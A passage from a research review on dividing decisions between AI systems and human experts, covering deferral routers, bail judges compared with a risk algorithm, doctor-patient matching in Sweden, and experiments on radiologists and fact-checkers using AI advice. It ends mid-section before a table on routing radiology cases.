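Saketos and colleagues consider a router that must learn how reliable the AI is while managing the queue. It gets feedback on whether the AI was wrong only when an expert reviews the case, which may happen much later. If the AI happens to be right in the first few reviewed cases, the router could permanently stop sending cases to experts. Their method therefore uses a deliberately low estimate of the AI's accuracy, so the router sends more cases to experts until it has enough reviews.

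In one test, language models answered each medical exam question 20 times, and the share of matching answers served as a measure of confidence. Even when all 20 answers matched, one model was right only 79% of the time and a smaller one 68%. Compared with the best possible policy, a router that treated this confidence as the probability of being right lost 20 to 65 times as much as the best version of the learning method. The experts in these tests were always right, so the results apply to deciding when to ask an expert, not which expert to ask.

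Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents*, want an AI agent to ask for help as rarely as possible while missing no more than a set share of the tasks on which help would have mattered. If help would improve 100 tasks and the limit is 10%, the agent can miss ten of them. The best policy is to ask whenever the chance that help will matter is above a threshold. Their method also makes some requests at random so that it keeps learning when help matters. It treats every request as an equal burden, however busy the person is.

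*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) studies several agents that share one person. Each agent is missing a fact. It can search old records, work on parts of the task that don't need the fact, or ask the person, who is available only some of the time and answers one question at a time. An agent with other work to do should sometimes ask sooner than an idle one, because it can keep working while it waits for an answer but would have to stop to search.

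They also prove that no set of fixed priority scores for questions is right for every queue. In their example, task A is the most urgent, but searching the records has a 75% chance of finding its missing fact. Task B is less urgent, and a search has only a 10% chance. If these are the only tasks, the person should answer A first. If there is also a task C, which is even less urgent but can't be resolved from the records, the person should answer B first. The search will probably resolve A in the meantime, which frees the person to answer C.

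Wang and colleagues' method adds up the penalties for the delays that each pair of tasks cause each other. If neither task can proceed without an answer, the pair's penalty is the average wait for the person multiplied by the smaller of the two tasks' delay penalties per period. If those are 4 and 1 and the person is available half the time, the average wait is two periods and the pair's penalty is 1 × 2 = 2.

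On 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, the method came within 0.07% of the lowest possible cost on average. Its cost was 18% to 31% lower than that of simple rules such as always asking, but only 1.1% lower than that of a version that ignored how tasks delay one another. In a separate test, its advantage over that version grew from 2.3% with four tasks to 12.1% with 48, so coordination matters most when many agents depend on one person.

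Wang and colleagues also had language models carry out purchasing tasks, with a scripted person who always gave the right answer. When the person was available a quarter of the time and searching was expensive, the method saved 11.2% compared with the version that ignored delays to other tasks. The result varied widely across the ten sets of tasks.

### Differences that researchers build in

Simulated teams are a good way to test whether an algorithm can find a pattern known to exist, and how it handles absences or different error costs. In the fraud tests, changing only the mix of analysts changed which method did best.

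When researchers design simulated experts, they influence how much a system can gain by consulting them. Ramgolam and colleagues note that a system rarely defers if its simulated experts are too weak, and hardly needs its classifier if they are nearly perfect. In the DeCCaF tests, Alves and colleagues centred the analysts' average costs on the AI's, but capped them at 70% of the cost of rejecting everything. The AI's cost was above that cap in four of the six scenarios, so the design aimed to make every analyst better than the AI in those scenarios. They also varied the analysts' habits at random. These choices are reasonable for comparing algorithms, but the 8.4% reduction isn't an estimate of what a real bank would save.

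Sun, Strong and Noble (2026) report in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* that simulating experts remains standard. They tested deferral on 324 chest X-rays that up to ten real radiologists had read. Different radiologists had read different images, so they pooled the readings into a single composite reader. Deferral between this reader and an AI reached 92.0% accuracy, the same as the AI alone. On two larger datasets with real human readings but simulated AI answers, deferral beat the better of the human and the AI alone by 4.0 and 1.3 percentage points.

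Sun and colleagues suspect that the first dataset was too small. The simulated errors may also have been easier to learn, because their frequency depended only on the medical condition. When the router could also send a radiologist the case together with the AI's output, accuracy on the 324 images rose to 97.5%. So real readings can contain useful patterns, but the composite reader made it impossible to test whether choosing between radiologists would help.

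If real colleagues differ only slightly, choosing between them gains less and requires far more data. Suppose two analysts handle two equally common types of application and have opposite strengths. If each is right on 90% of one type and 70% of the other, choosing by type raises accuracy from 80% to 90%. Detecting the difference on one type takes about 60 past cases per analyst, by the formula for comparing two proportions. If the figures are 81% and 79%, the gain is one percentage point and detecting the difference takes about 6,300 cases per analyst.

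An analyst who reviewed ten applications of that type every working day would need more than two years to build such a record, and it would be useful only if the analyst's strengths didn't change during that time. Dang and colleagues' simulated experts did change over time, but the researchers also chose how fast they changed.

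## Records of judges and doctors: how much real experts differ

Courts and hospitals keep records of decisions about real cases, so researchers did not create any differences between colleagues that appear in them. But people who get harder cases look less skilled than they are, so comparing colleagues' results directly can be misleading.

Researchers therefore look for organisations that assign cases more or less by chance, for example by giving each one to whoever is free. Economists call this quasi-random assignment. Each expert then sees a similar mix of cases, so differences in results that are too large to be luck must come from the experts. Assignment is usually close to random only among cases that arrive at about the same time. A court's night shift may see different arrests from its day shift, so researchers compare judges who work similar shifts.

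Another obstacle is that some decisions make it hard to check whether they were correct. A defendant in jail can't miss a court date, so nobody finds out whether the judge was right to detain them. A bank may never learn whether an applicant it turned away was honest. Near-random assignment helps here too, because lenient judges release some defendants similar to those strict judges detain.

### Bail judges and an algorithm

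Bail judges decide whether defendants wait for trial at home or in jail. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 62 bail judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States, who decided 37,855 cases between October 2016 and March 2020. By law, these judges may consider only the risk of misconduct, which means missing a court date or being arrested for a new offence. A simple points system scores each defendant's risk and recommends release or detention. The judge sees the recommendation before deciding, so the system advises judges rather than deferring to them.

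Defendants went free before trial in 83% of cases. Judges overrode 12% of the algorithm's recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain. They worked in rotating shifts, so chance largely determined which judge a defendant got.

A lenient judge will usually release more high-risk defendants than a strict one, even if both are equally good at predicting misconduct. To separate skill from leniency, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who releases 80% of defendants, the benchmark is the misconduct rate that would have resulted from releasing the 80% with the lowest risk scores. Since the number released is the same, any difference in misconduct must come from whom the judge chose to release. Other economists, including Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, estimate skill and leniency together, which requires more assumptions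 about how people make decisions.

The benchmark includes some people whom judges detained, and nobody knows how they would have behaved if released. The share of judges who do worse than the algorithm could therefore be anywhere from 0% to 98%. The upper figure rests on the extreme assumption that all of these people would have behaved well, and the lower figure on the opposite extreme, that all of them would have offended.

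Near-random assignment narrows this range. Suppose that, among defendants with low risk scores, judges who release 80% see a misconduct rate of 12%, and judges who release 90% see a rate of 13%. Extending this trend to a release rate of 100% gives an estimated misconduct rate of 14% for the whole low-risk group, including those whom some judges detained. Angelova and colleagues repeated this calculation for many cut-offs in the risk score. They estimated a misconduct rate of 13.8% if the court released everyone the algorithm recommended releasing, and 14.7% if it released every defendant.

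### Most judges did worse than the algorithm

Judges' decisions led to 2.4 percentage points more misconduct than the algorithm would have produced at the same release rates. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that 10%, or about six judges, did better. These shares are the same in the journal version. They also estimate that 69% of the judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random.

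The comparison with the algorithm is more reliable than the comparison with random release. For most groups with low risk scores, at least one judge released everyone, so the benchmark relies less on extending a line beyond the data. Even when Angelova and colleagues extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and made the most favourable assumption about everyone else, at least 87% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

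Evaluating random release requires an estimate of the misconduct rate if the court released everybody. That estimate is 14.7%, but the rate among people actually released was 15.9%. For the overall rate to be 14.7%, the people in jail would have had a rate of about 9%. Surprisingly, this would mean judges detained safer people than they released. The 14.7% has a standard error of one percentage point, enough to move the 9% by about six points. The 69% is also uncertain, with a standard error of 14 points.

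Angelova and colleagues tested whether judges who looked unskilled were pursuing some other aim, such as preventing violent crime. The results were similar when they counted only new arrests for violence, or weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society. They also divided defendants by race, age, education and the seriousness of the charge, and at least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm in every group. Matching judges to these broad groups therefore wouldn't have made most of them better than the algorithm.

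### What the better judges did differently

To study what made some judges better, Angelova and colleagues called judges "low-skill" if they were at least 90% likely to be worse than the algorithm, and "high-skill" otherwise. A judge who was 85% likely to be worse therefore counted as high-skill. Even so, the high-skill group averaged 1.5 points less misconduct than the algorithm, while the low-skill group averaged 3.5 points more.

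The high-skill and low-skill judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and made similar use of the facts it scored, such as age and past arrests. Angelova and colleagues trained a model to predict each group's decisions from those facts alone. Following either model would have led to nearly the same misconduct rate. The high-skill judges did better than the model of their decisions, while the low-skill judges did worse than theirs. This suggests the groups differed in how they used information the algorithm didn't have.

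Some of that information was in the written report that judges read before each hearing. Low-skill judges were harsher than high-skill judges on defendants who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact was a strong sign of risk. They were more lenient when the report listed aggravating factors, which did predict misconduct. In a survey, low-skill judges said they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race, while high-skill judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and what the defendant could afford to pay.

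Low-skill judges also reacted more to events unrelated to the case. After they heard that a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The rate for high-skill judges hardly changed.

Low-skill judges trailed the algorithm by 3.5 points. A model that used everything recorded from the written reports accounted for only about 1.0 of those points, and inconsistency probably accounted for much of the rest. A court can avoid a judge's inconsistent decisions by choosing someone else, but not by sending that judge a different type of case.

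The high-skill judges may owe part of their advantage to the conditions they set for release, as well as to good prediction. They were 13 points more likely to require supervision before trial and 9 points more likely to set conditions about drugs or alcohol, which could include treatment. If these conditions helped released people avoid misconduct, a system that asked the judges only for a yes or no would lose that part of their advantage.

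### Could a court identify the better judges in advance?

A court would learn little about judges' skill from their CVs. Angelova and colleagues found that skill was not significantly related to experience, sex, race, political affiliation, having a law degree or having worked as a prosecutor. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group, with a standard error of 12 points. But the study tested eight characteristics, and if none of them mattered and the tests were independent, there would still be about a one-in-three chance that at least one would look significant.

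Past results are more useful, because much of the difference between judges persists over time. Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, and found a correlation of 0.64 between performance in the two halves after allowing for statistical noise. If a judge's earlier cases predicted a misconduct rate one point further above the algorithm's, the gap in later cases was on average 0.69 points larger.

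Individual judges are still hard to assess. The average judge had about 610 cases and released about 500 of the defendants. At a misconduct rate of 16%, the standard error of that judge's rate is about 1.6 points, which is large compared with the average gap of 2.4 points between judges and the algorithm. The court's records, collected over more than three years, are enough to show that a group of judges with poor results will probably continue to do badly. But to tell which of two colleagues is better, the court would often need many more cases, like the bank comparing two fraud analysts.

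### Swedish doctors with different strengths

Bail judges in this city have one legal aim, but a family doctor has several, such as spotting dangerous conditions and avoiding unnecessary antibiotics. In *Matchning mellan läkare och patienter* ("Matching doctors and patients"), Dahlstrand (2024) examined whether the same doctors do well on all of them. The study covers 354 doctors and about 200,000 patients who used a Swedish online service between 2016 and 2018.

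The service assigned each drop-in patient to the first available doctor in the country. Dahlstrand left out patients who had booked a particular doctor. She also left out specialists in children's medicine, because the service tended to send children to them. The remaining assignments were close to random for a given date and time of day. National health records showed what happened to each patient afterwards.

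Doctors differed in how often they prescribed antibiotics against medical guidelines, and in how many of their patients later had a hospital admission that good primary care could have prevented. Dahlstrand found no strong evidence that the same doctors were best at everything. Doctors who followed the antibiotic guidelines more closely may have been slightly worse at preventing these admissions, though that correlation was not quite statistically significant. The correlations are imprecise, so there could still be a general skill that helps with every task.

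Even large differences between doctors don't guarantee a gain from matching patients to doctors. Some doctors' patients were less likely to need more treatment elsewhere in primary care, but the benefit of seeing these doctors was about the same for patients at high and low risk of needing it, so if two patients swapped doctors, one would gain about as much as the other lost.

Matching helps when a doctor's skill matters more for some patients than for others. Dahlstrand classed patients as high-risk if they had had an avoidable admission in the previous three years. About 4% of patients were high-risk, and 3.9% of them had an avoidable admission within 90 days, compared with 0.5% of all patients.

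Suppose a high-risk and a low-risk patient swap doctors, and the high-risk patient's new doctor is one standard deviation better at preventing these admissions than the old one. That is roughly the gap between a median doctor and one who is better than 84% of colleagues. Dahlstrand estimates that the swap lowers the high-risk patient's chance of admission by 0.41 percentage points and raises the low-risk patient's by 0.03, a net reduction of 0.38 points with a standard error of 0.20.

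### How much matching could gain

Dahlstrand used these estimates to simulate sending high-risk patients to the doctors best at preventing avoidable admissions. Total avoidable admissions fell by 8%, or about four per 10,000 patients. In a separate simulation aimed at reducing antibiotic prescriptions that went against the guidelines, those prescriptions fell by 3%, or about five per 10,000 patients. Neither simulation significantly worsened the other outcomes Dahlstrand measured.

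The figure for avoidable admissions is uncertain because they are so rare. A rate of 0.5% means about 1,000 admissions in the dataset, or fewer than three per doctor. Two of Dahlstrand's estimates are also difficult to reconcile. One implies that a doctor one standard deviation better than average lowers a patient's chance of an avoidable admission from 0.51% to 0.02%. The estimates behind the simulation imply that such a doctor lowers it by only about 0.04 percentage points on average, roughly a tenth as much.

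Successive versions of the study have reported different gains. Dahlstrand (2023), in *Defying Distance?*, estimated that reassigning only 2% of patients would cut avoidable admissions by 20%. That draft covered 150 doctors and used a detailed risk score. It estimated doctors' skills from one part of the data and the gains from matching from another, so that doctors' luck wouldn't make matching look better than it was. By 2024, the study covered more than twice as many doctors and used a simpler definition of risk, and the estimated reduction had fallen to 8%.

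The most recent version, which uses a different main outcome, estimates that matching would reduce emergency department visits by 4.4% and prescriptions against the guidelines by 3.1%. Both estimates have a standard error of 1.3 points, so plausible reductions are roughly 2% to 7% for emergency visits and 0.6% to 5.6% for prescriptions. The 4.4% isn't simply a correction of the earlier 20%, because the two figures measure different things. Emergency visits are probably a better basis for comparing doctors because they are more common than avoidable admissions. The estimate for antibiotics has hardly changed since 2024, which makes it more convincing.

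All of these gains are calculated, since the service didn't actually match patients to doctors this way. The simulations assume that doctors would do equally well with a different mix of patients, but a doctor who saw many more high-risk patients might get tired, or might improve with practice. Some patients would also have to wait longer for the right doctor.

Dahlstrand also compared matching with hiring better doctors. In the 2023 draft, doctors above the median at three important tasks worked up to 70% more hours, replacing doctors below it. The gains were considerably smaller than those from matching. In the 2024 study, matching was again better at reducing hospital admissions. For antibiotics, a large enough increase in general skill could do about as well as matching, though Dahlstrand notes this might be difficult or expensive to achieve.

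Matching would also change which doctors low-income patients see. Under random assignment, about 11% of patients in the lowest income group saw a doctor from the top tenth for preventing avoidable admissions. Matching raised this to about 16% in the 2024 simulation, because low-income patients were more often at high risk. Matching to reduce antibiotic prescriptions had the opposite effect, because these patients were less likely to need a strict prescriber.

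### Radiologists who accept or reject an AI's findings

Records can also show how differently colleagues respond to the same AI. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, studied 117,063 scans that 389 radiologists read at eight hospital sites between 2012 and 2024. Doctors had ordered the scans to look for a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. The sites introduced an AI system between 2019 and 2022, and 187 of the radiologists read 62,915 scans after that. The table shows how often they and the AI agreed, as a share of all those scans:

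| | AI finds a clot | AI finds no clot |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist finds a clot | 8.9% | 1.6% |
| Radiologist finds no clot | 1.7% | 87.8% |

On average, a radiologist agreed with the AI on 84% of the scans it flagged and 97% of those it didn't. They disagreed on 3.3% of scans, about 2,100 in total, or 11 per radiologist. Choosing between the radiologist and the AI could matter only on these scans.

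Radiologists rejected about 30% of the AI's flags in the first year and 12% by the second. They may have learned that the flags were usually right or stopped checking them as carefully, and the records of agreement fit either explanation.

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues report that some radiologists rejected half of the AI's flags while others accepted nearly all of them. Luck probably explains part of this range, because many radiologists read few of these scans. A typical radiologist read about five a month, so the AI flagged about seven of their scans a year. Someone who rejects 12% of flags in the long run has a 41% chance of rejecting none out of seven. In the quarter of radiologists who read the fewest, the typical total was seven scans, of which the AI would have flagged about one, and with a single flag their agreement rate would be either 0% or 100%.

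Among the radiologists, women rejected 12% of the AI's flags and men 18%, a statistically significant difference. Experience had no clear relationship with agreement. Radiologists who looked at the AI's highlighted image for about a quarter of its flags agreed with it most often, on 91% of flagged scans. Agreement was 81% among those who looked much less or much more often. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that those who looked less ignored the AI, while those who looked more examined its evidence and found reasons to disagree.

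These differences in agreement don't show who was right. A radiologist who rejects half of the AI's flags could be correcting its mistakes or missing clots. Follow-up scans can't settle this for most patients, because only 3.8% had one within 30 days. Among the rescanned patients in whom only the radiologist had first found a clot, 54% had a second scan on which neither the radiologist nor the AI found one. The published percentages are consistent with a group of only 48 patients.

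A clear second scan doesn't prove that the first diagnosis was wrong, because the clot may have gone by then. Even when the radiologist and the AI had both found a clot on the first scan, they both found one again in only 36% of follow-up scans. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues plan to use near-random assignment of patients to estimate how the AI affects radiologists' skill and patients' health.

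### What a single decision per case leaves out

When cases are assigned almost at random, one decision per case is enough to compare experts' average results. To learn whether two radiologists miss the same clots, and so how much a second reading would add, both must read the same scans.

Dividing the records by type of case also leaves little data on each type. If the average bail judge's 610 cases fell into ten equally common types, the standard error of the judge's misconduct rate on one type would be about five percentage points. Dahlstrand's study avoids part of this problem by estimating how a given level of skill affects high-risk patients across all doctors, rather than each doctor's results with each type of patient. This works only if doctors with the same measured skill have similar effects on similar patients.

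The judges also saw the algorithm's output before deciding, as did the radiologists once their hospitals had the AI. Those records therefore don't show who would decide best without an algorithm's help.

An organisation can make its records more useful for choosing between people. Dahlstrand suggests that a healthcare provider could first assign patients to doctors at random to measure the doctors' skills, and then use those measurements to match patients with doctors. An organisation could also have several colleagues independently judge the same sample of cases to find out whether their errors overlap, though this takes more staff time.

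## Experiments comparing advice with handing the case over

Records show what people decided with the advice they happened to get. In an experiment, researchers choose who sees the AI's output and on which cases, so they can measure how similar people decide with and without it. They can also compare advice directly with deferral, in which the AI decides some cases and hands the rest to people. Most experiments so far have tested only advice.

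### What happens on average when people get advice

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people alone, the AI alone and the two together performed. Many experiments had several conditions, so there were 370 comparisons.

The experiments scored performance in different ways, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted each result into Hedges' g. This is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores, with a correction for small samples. On average, the combinations did worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone, with a g of −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). On a test where individual scores have a standard deviation of ten points, that would be a gap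 of about 2.3 points. The combinations did better than people alone, with an average g of +0.64, so the AI usually helped people, but not enough to make the combination worthwhile on performance alone.

The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. Combining them produced a gain of 0.46 over people alone when people were better, and a loss of 0.54 compared with the AI alone when the AI was better. One research team in the sample used the same set-up for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and people with the AI's help 69%. In identifying birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with its help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it.

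The meta-analysis compares tasks, so it doesn't test whether this pattern also holds between colleagues doing the same task. If it does, an organisation should show the AI's output to those who outperform the AI and be more careful about showing it to the others.

It also provides little evidence about routing. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision. Only three experiments divided parts of the task between people and AI in advance. Their average g was +0.22, but the confidence interval runs from −0.42 to +0.87, so the true effect could be anything from a substantial loss to a large gain.

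Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. Their search produced 420 papers, but only 54 experiments had also measured the AI alone. In these, human-AI combinations did worse on average than the better of the human or the AI alone (g = −0.35, or −0.20 without outliers). Dividing the labour was associated with better results this time. This is weak evidence for routing, because they tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments that divide the labour may also differ from the others in other ways.

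Part of the average loss may come from how short the experiments are. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. A typical study had a single session of about 30 cases and never told participants the right answers, so they had little chance to learn when the AI was reliable. The ten studies that did give the right answers had an average g of +0.12, compared with −0.17 for the rest. Neither figure is clearly different from zero, and no study compared participants with and without feedback.

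### An inventory game in which advice beat both sources

Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, found a gain on a task where each decision affects later ones. They asked 69 people in a classroom to manage the stock of three fashion products, one per game, using real sales data. In each period, the player chose how much to order without knowing future demand. In one game, some orders never arrived. The score was the player's profit as a share of the profit from meeting all demand with nothing left over.

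| Who places the orders | Average score |
|---|---|
| A standard ordering formula | 0.376 |
| A person who sees the formula's recommendation | 0.466 |
| A language model that sees the formula's recommendation | 0.482 |
| A person who sees both recommendations and the model's reasons | 0.534 |
| A language model, with guidance from a person every four periods | 0.464 |

Players who saw the model's recommendation and reasons scored about 10% more than the player or the model alone, whichever was better. Players and the model did almost equally well alone, which in theory leaves the most room for a gain. The model's written reasons may also have helped, because players could see what it had failed to account for. For example, the model sometimes kept counting orders that had gone missing as stock in transit, and players corrected for this by ordering more.

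The "person alone" in this comparison still had the formula's recommendation, so the experiment measures what a language model adds to an existing system. An unaided person might have scored higher or lower.

An average gain could also arise without any player outperforming both the model and their own unaided play, if weak players copied the model and strong players ignored it. To rule this out, Baek and colleagues compared the distribution of scores with the model to the distribution without it, after replacing each unaided score with the model's own wherever the model's was higher. For example, if 70% of players in the adjusted distribution fell below some score, but only 10% of players with the model did, then at least 60% of players must have done better with the model than either they or the model would have done alone. The actual minimum was between 30% and 60%, depending on the game.

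Some of those gains could be luck, since each player's result came from a single game, while the model's benchmark was an average over 100 runs. In the game with the 30% figure, the average effect was slightly negative, so the other players together must have lost at least as much as these players gained.

In the last row of the table, the setup closest to handing over the work, the model placed the orders and a person occasionally steered it. The pair did no better than the model alone. People added more when they made each decision themselves.

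### Measuring one curve instead of testing every design

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) compared advice, deferral and a mixture of the two in one experiment. Participants judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true or false, and could look things up online. The AI, GPT-4o without internet access, gave each statement a calibrated probability x of being true.

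A designer could automate any range of x, and could show people the exact probability, a rough version of it or nothing. Testing every possibility would be hopeless. Agarwal and colleagues instead measured a single curve:

V(x) = the probability that a person classifies a statement correctly after seeing x.

They assumed that a person's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, and not on how the system produced it. Someone who learns that 57% of a batch of statements are true should do as well as someone who sees a separate rating of 57% on each one. If that holds, V(x) is enough to predict how any of these designs will perform. Following the AI gives an accuracy of x or 1 − x, whichever is larger, so the best a system can do on a statement without blurring the AI's probability is

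W(x) = max{V(x), x, 1 − x}.

In the first stage, in July 2024, 1,501 participants each judged 30 statements and always saw x. They were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have reached by copying the AI. But the averages conceal where each was better:

| AI's probability that the statement is true | Accuracy from following the AI | Accuracy of a person who sees this probability |
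|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 50% | 50% | 62% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

People did better than the AI when x was between 0.33 and 0.69, and worse when the AI was more confident than that. The best design is therefore to let the AI decide the cases where it is confident and hand the rest to people.

The curve also implies that people do better with exact probabilities than with an average, because it bends upwards at both ends. Suppose half the statements in a batch have a 24% chance of being true and the other half have an 81% chance. People who see these figures are right on about 76% of the batch. If they know only that the batch averages about 52%, the curve predicts that they will be right on about 63%.

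### Five designs and a second group of people

The second stage, in September 2024, tested these predictions on about 2,000 new participants. Each judged eight statements under each of five designs. The table gives the accuracy of the whole system, including the statements that the AI decided:

| Design | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Automate confident cases, delegate the rest and show x | 75.1% | 74.9% |
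| Automate confident cases, delegate the rest without showing x | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People decide everything and see x | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three ratings | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything without the AI | 67.3% | 68.9% |

When people have to make every decision, advice from the AI adds more than three points. Advice hardly matters once the AI can decide the cases it is confident about. Handing the uncertain statements to people without advice beat full automation by 1.4 points. Showing people the AI's probabilities for those statements added only another 0.2 points, which could easily be chance, and people get little information from a probability near 50%.

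Withholding the advice also saved time. Participants spent an average of about 45 seconds per statement when they decided everything with advice, about 20 seconds when the system automated the confident cases and showed x on the rest, and 16 seconds when it automated slightly more cases and showed nothing. These averages include all statements, with automated ones counted as zero.

Agarwal and colleagues also calculated how well a statistical model could do with both the AI's probability and each participant's own assessment. It reached 75.3%, so a better way of combining the two would have improved very little on simple deferral. However, their AI gave participants only a probability. The inventory players saw the model's reasons and gained much more from advice, but the two tasks differ in too many other ways to show that the reasons caused the larger gain.

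The predictions were least accurate for people working without the AI, who did 1.6 points better than predicted. Agarwal and colleagues think this is because statements that are easy for the AI also tend to be easier for people. The assumption behind V(x) therefore isn't exactly right, but it was accurate enough to rank the main designs correctly.

### Different people, the same cut-offs

Participants differed in ways the researchers could predict, for example from their answers to comprehension questions or their accuracy on the first few statements. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that adapting the system's design to these differences would barely improve accuracy, because moving a cut-off affects only the cases near it, where the person and the AI are about equally accurate.

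This result isn't evidence against choosing between people, because the system in the calculation adapts to whoever is working and never sends a statement to someone else. Suppose one participant is right on 60% of the uncertain statements and another on 68%. Moving an uncertain statement from the first to the second raises the chance of a correct answer by eight percentage points, even if neither person's cut-offs change. The experiment assigned statements at random, so it didn't test this kind of gain.

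### The same calculation with a better AI

V(x) describes people, not the AI, so Agarwal and colleagues could use it to estimate the effect of a newer model without another experiment. They gave 5,000 of the statements to GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, and let it search the web.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol with web search |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything and see x | 74.1% | 83.0% |
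| Best mixture | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements that go to people in the best mixture | 45.5% | 13.9% |

The best mixture still sends about one statement in seven to a person, but it beats full automation by only 0.4 points, compared with 2.3 for the older model. The average gain per delegated statement is also smaller, about three points instead of five, because most of the statements Sol has low confidence in lie near the cut-offs. If people had to make every decision with Sol's advice, the system would be less accurate than Sol alone.

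Even the estimate of 0.4 points may be too high. It assumes that a person who sees "50%" from Sol would be right as often as the participants who saw "50%" from GPT-4o in 2024. Those participants had an advantage because they could search the web and GPT-4o could not. Sol can search too, so a statement it still rates at 50% after a search is probably harder for people as well.

The table also overstates how many errors Sol leaves to correct. Agarwal and colleagues checked 20 of Sol's apparent errors and found that the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12. If that small sample is typical, Sol's true error rate is closer to 5% than 14%.

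The participants in this experiment were members of the public, whose main advantage over the older model was access to a search engine. Specialists with private information, such as a doctor who has examined the patient, could keep an advantage for longer.

### Radiologists with and without an AI's predictions

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment that varied whether professional radiologists saw an AI's predictions for a chest X-ray and whether they saw contextual information, such as the patient's clinical history. The contextual information improved performance on average, but the AI's predictions did not.

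The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own judgment, an error called correlation neglect. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists can overcome these mistakes, the best design gives most cases to either a person or the AI alone, and few to a person with the AI's help. Pranav Rajpurkar, who co-authored the study, and the physician Eric Topol called for a clear separation of roles on similar grounds in an editorial published by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025).

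The fact-checkers made a different mistake. They listened to the AI but greatly overrated their own information. Each study estimated how much weight its participants gave to the AI and to their own information, on a scale where 1 would be correct if the two sources were independent. Radiologists gave the AI 0.26 and their own judgment 0.87, while fact-checkers gave the AI 0.8 and themselves 1.6. When the fact-checkers were certain that a statement was false, it was true 29% of the time. Correcting this overconfidence would have raised their accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting their slight neglect of the AI would have added only 0.1.

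Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may understand their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs may trust the advice but misjudge their own abilities. If people in the same office differ like this, they would need different kinds of help using the AI. Handing the case over without advice avoids both problems.

### Which radiologists gain from advice

Collab-CXR, the public dataset from the radiologist experiment, contains 227 radiologists' assessments of 324 patients' X-rays, collected in three versions of the experiment. In the largest, 159 radiologists each read one set of cases with the AI and a different set without it. In the other two, radiologists read the same cases with and without the AI.

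Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, used data from all 227 radiologists to find out who gains from advice. He counted a radiologist as right on a possible finding, such as a rib fracture, if they agreed with the average view of five experts. Accuracy was 90.1% without the AI and 90.6% with it. An earlier analysis of 140 of the radiologists, by Yu and colleagues, found that a radiologist's performance without the AI didn't consistently predict how much they would gain from it.

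Martin added a second characteristic, how closely a radiologist's average confidence matched their average accuracy. Among radiologists whose confidence matched their accuracy about equally well, those whose accuracy was one standard deviation lower gained 0.7 points more from the AI. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose confidence matched it one standard deviation better gained 0.5 points more. His model therefore predicts a gain of about 1.7 points for a less accurate radiologist with a realistic view of their own ability, and a loss of about 0.7 points for a more accurate one with an unrealistic view.

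A radiologist who happened to do badly without the AI would look both unskilled and much improved by it, which could create a false link between low skill and large gains. Martin avoided this by measuring each radiologist's skill and confidence on patients other than the one used to measure the gain. The result for confidence is still fragile, because it was no longer statistically significant when he measured calibration in more detail or when he used only a list of 140 radiologists supplied with the earlier study.

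A radiologist who gains from the AI's advice may still be a worse choice for a case than a colleague who doesn't. Suppose the first radiologist is right on 88% of findings working alone and 90% with the AI, while the colleague is right on 92% either way. If both are free, the colleague should get the case. The AI should advise the first radiologist if they are reading the case anyway.

### Routing between the AI and radiologists

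In *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds*, Gao, Pang and colleagues (2026) used the readings of the 159 radiologists to train a router that chooses among three options for each case: the AI, a radiologist without the AI's prediction, or a radiologist with it. They looked at two findings, airspace opacity and abnormalities in the area around the heart. They scored each result by how close the stated probability was to the right answer, and subtracted a penalty for each use of a radiologist.

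The router adjusted to the fee without retraining. With no fee, it used radiologists for 94% of the opacity decisions and 79% of the heart-area decisions. At a fee of 0.02, the figures were 54% and 2%. At 0.10, it left every decision to the AI.

Gao and colleagues compared the router with the best single option for both findings together. Their results also make it possible to calculate a middle course, which uses one fixed option for each finding. With fees of up to 0.05, the best fixed choice is to give heart-area decisions to the AI and opacity decisions to radiologists who see the AI's prediction. These are average scores for the two findings, after fees:

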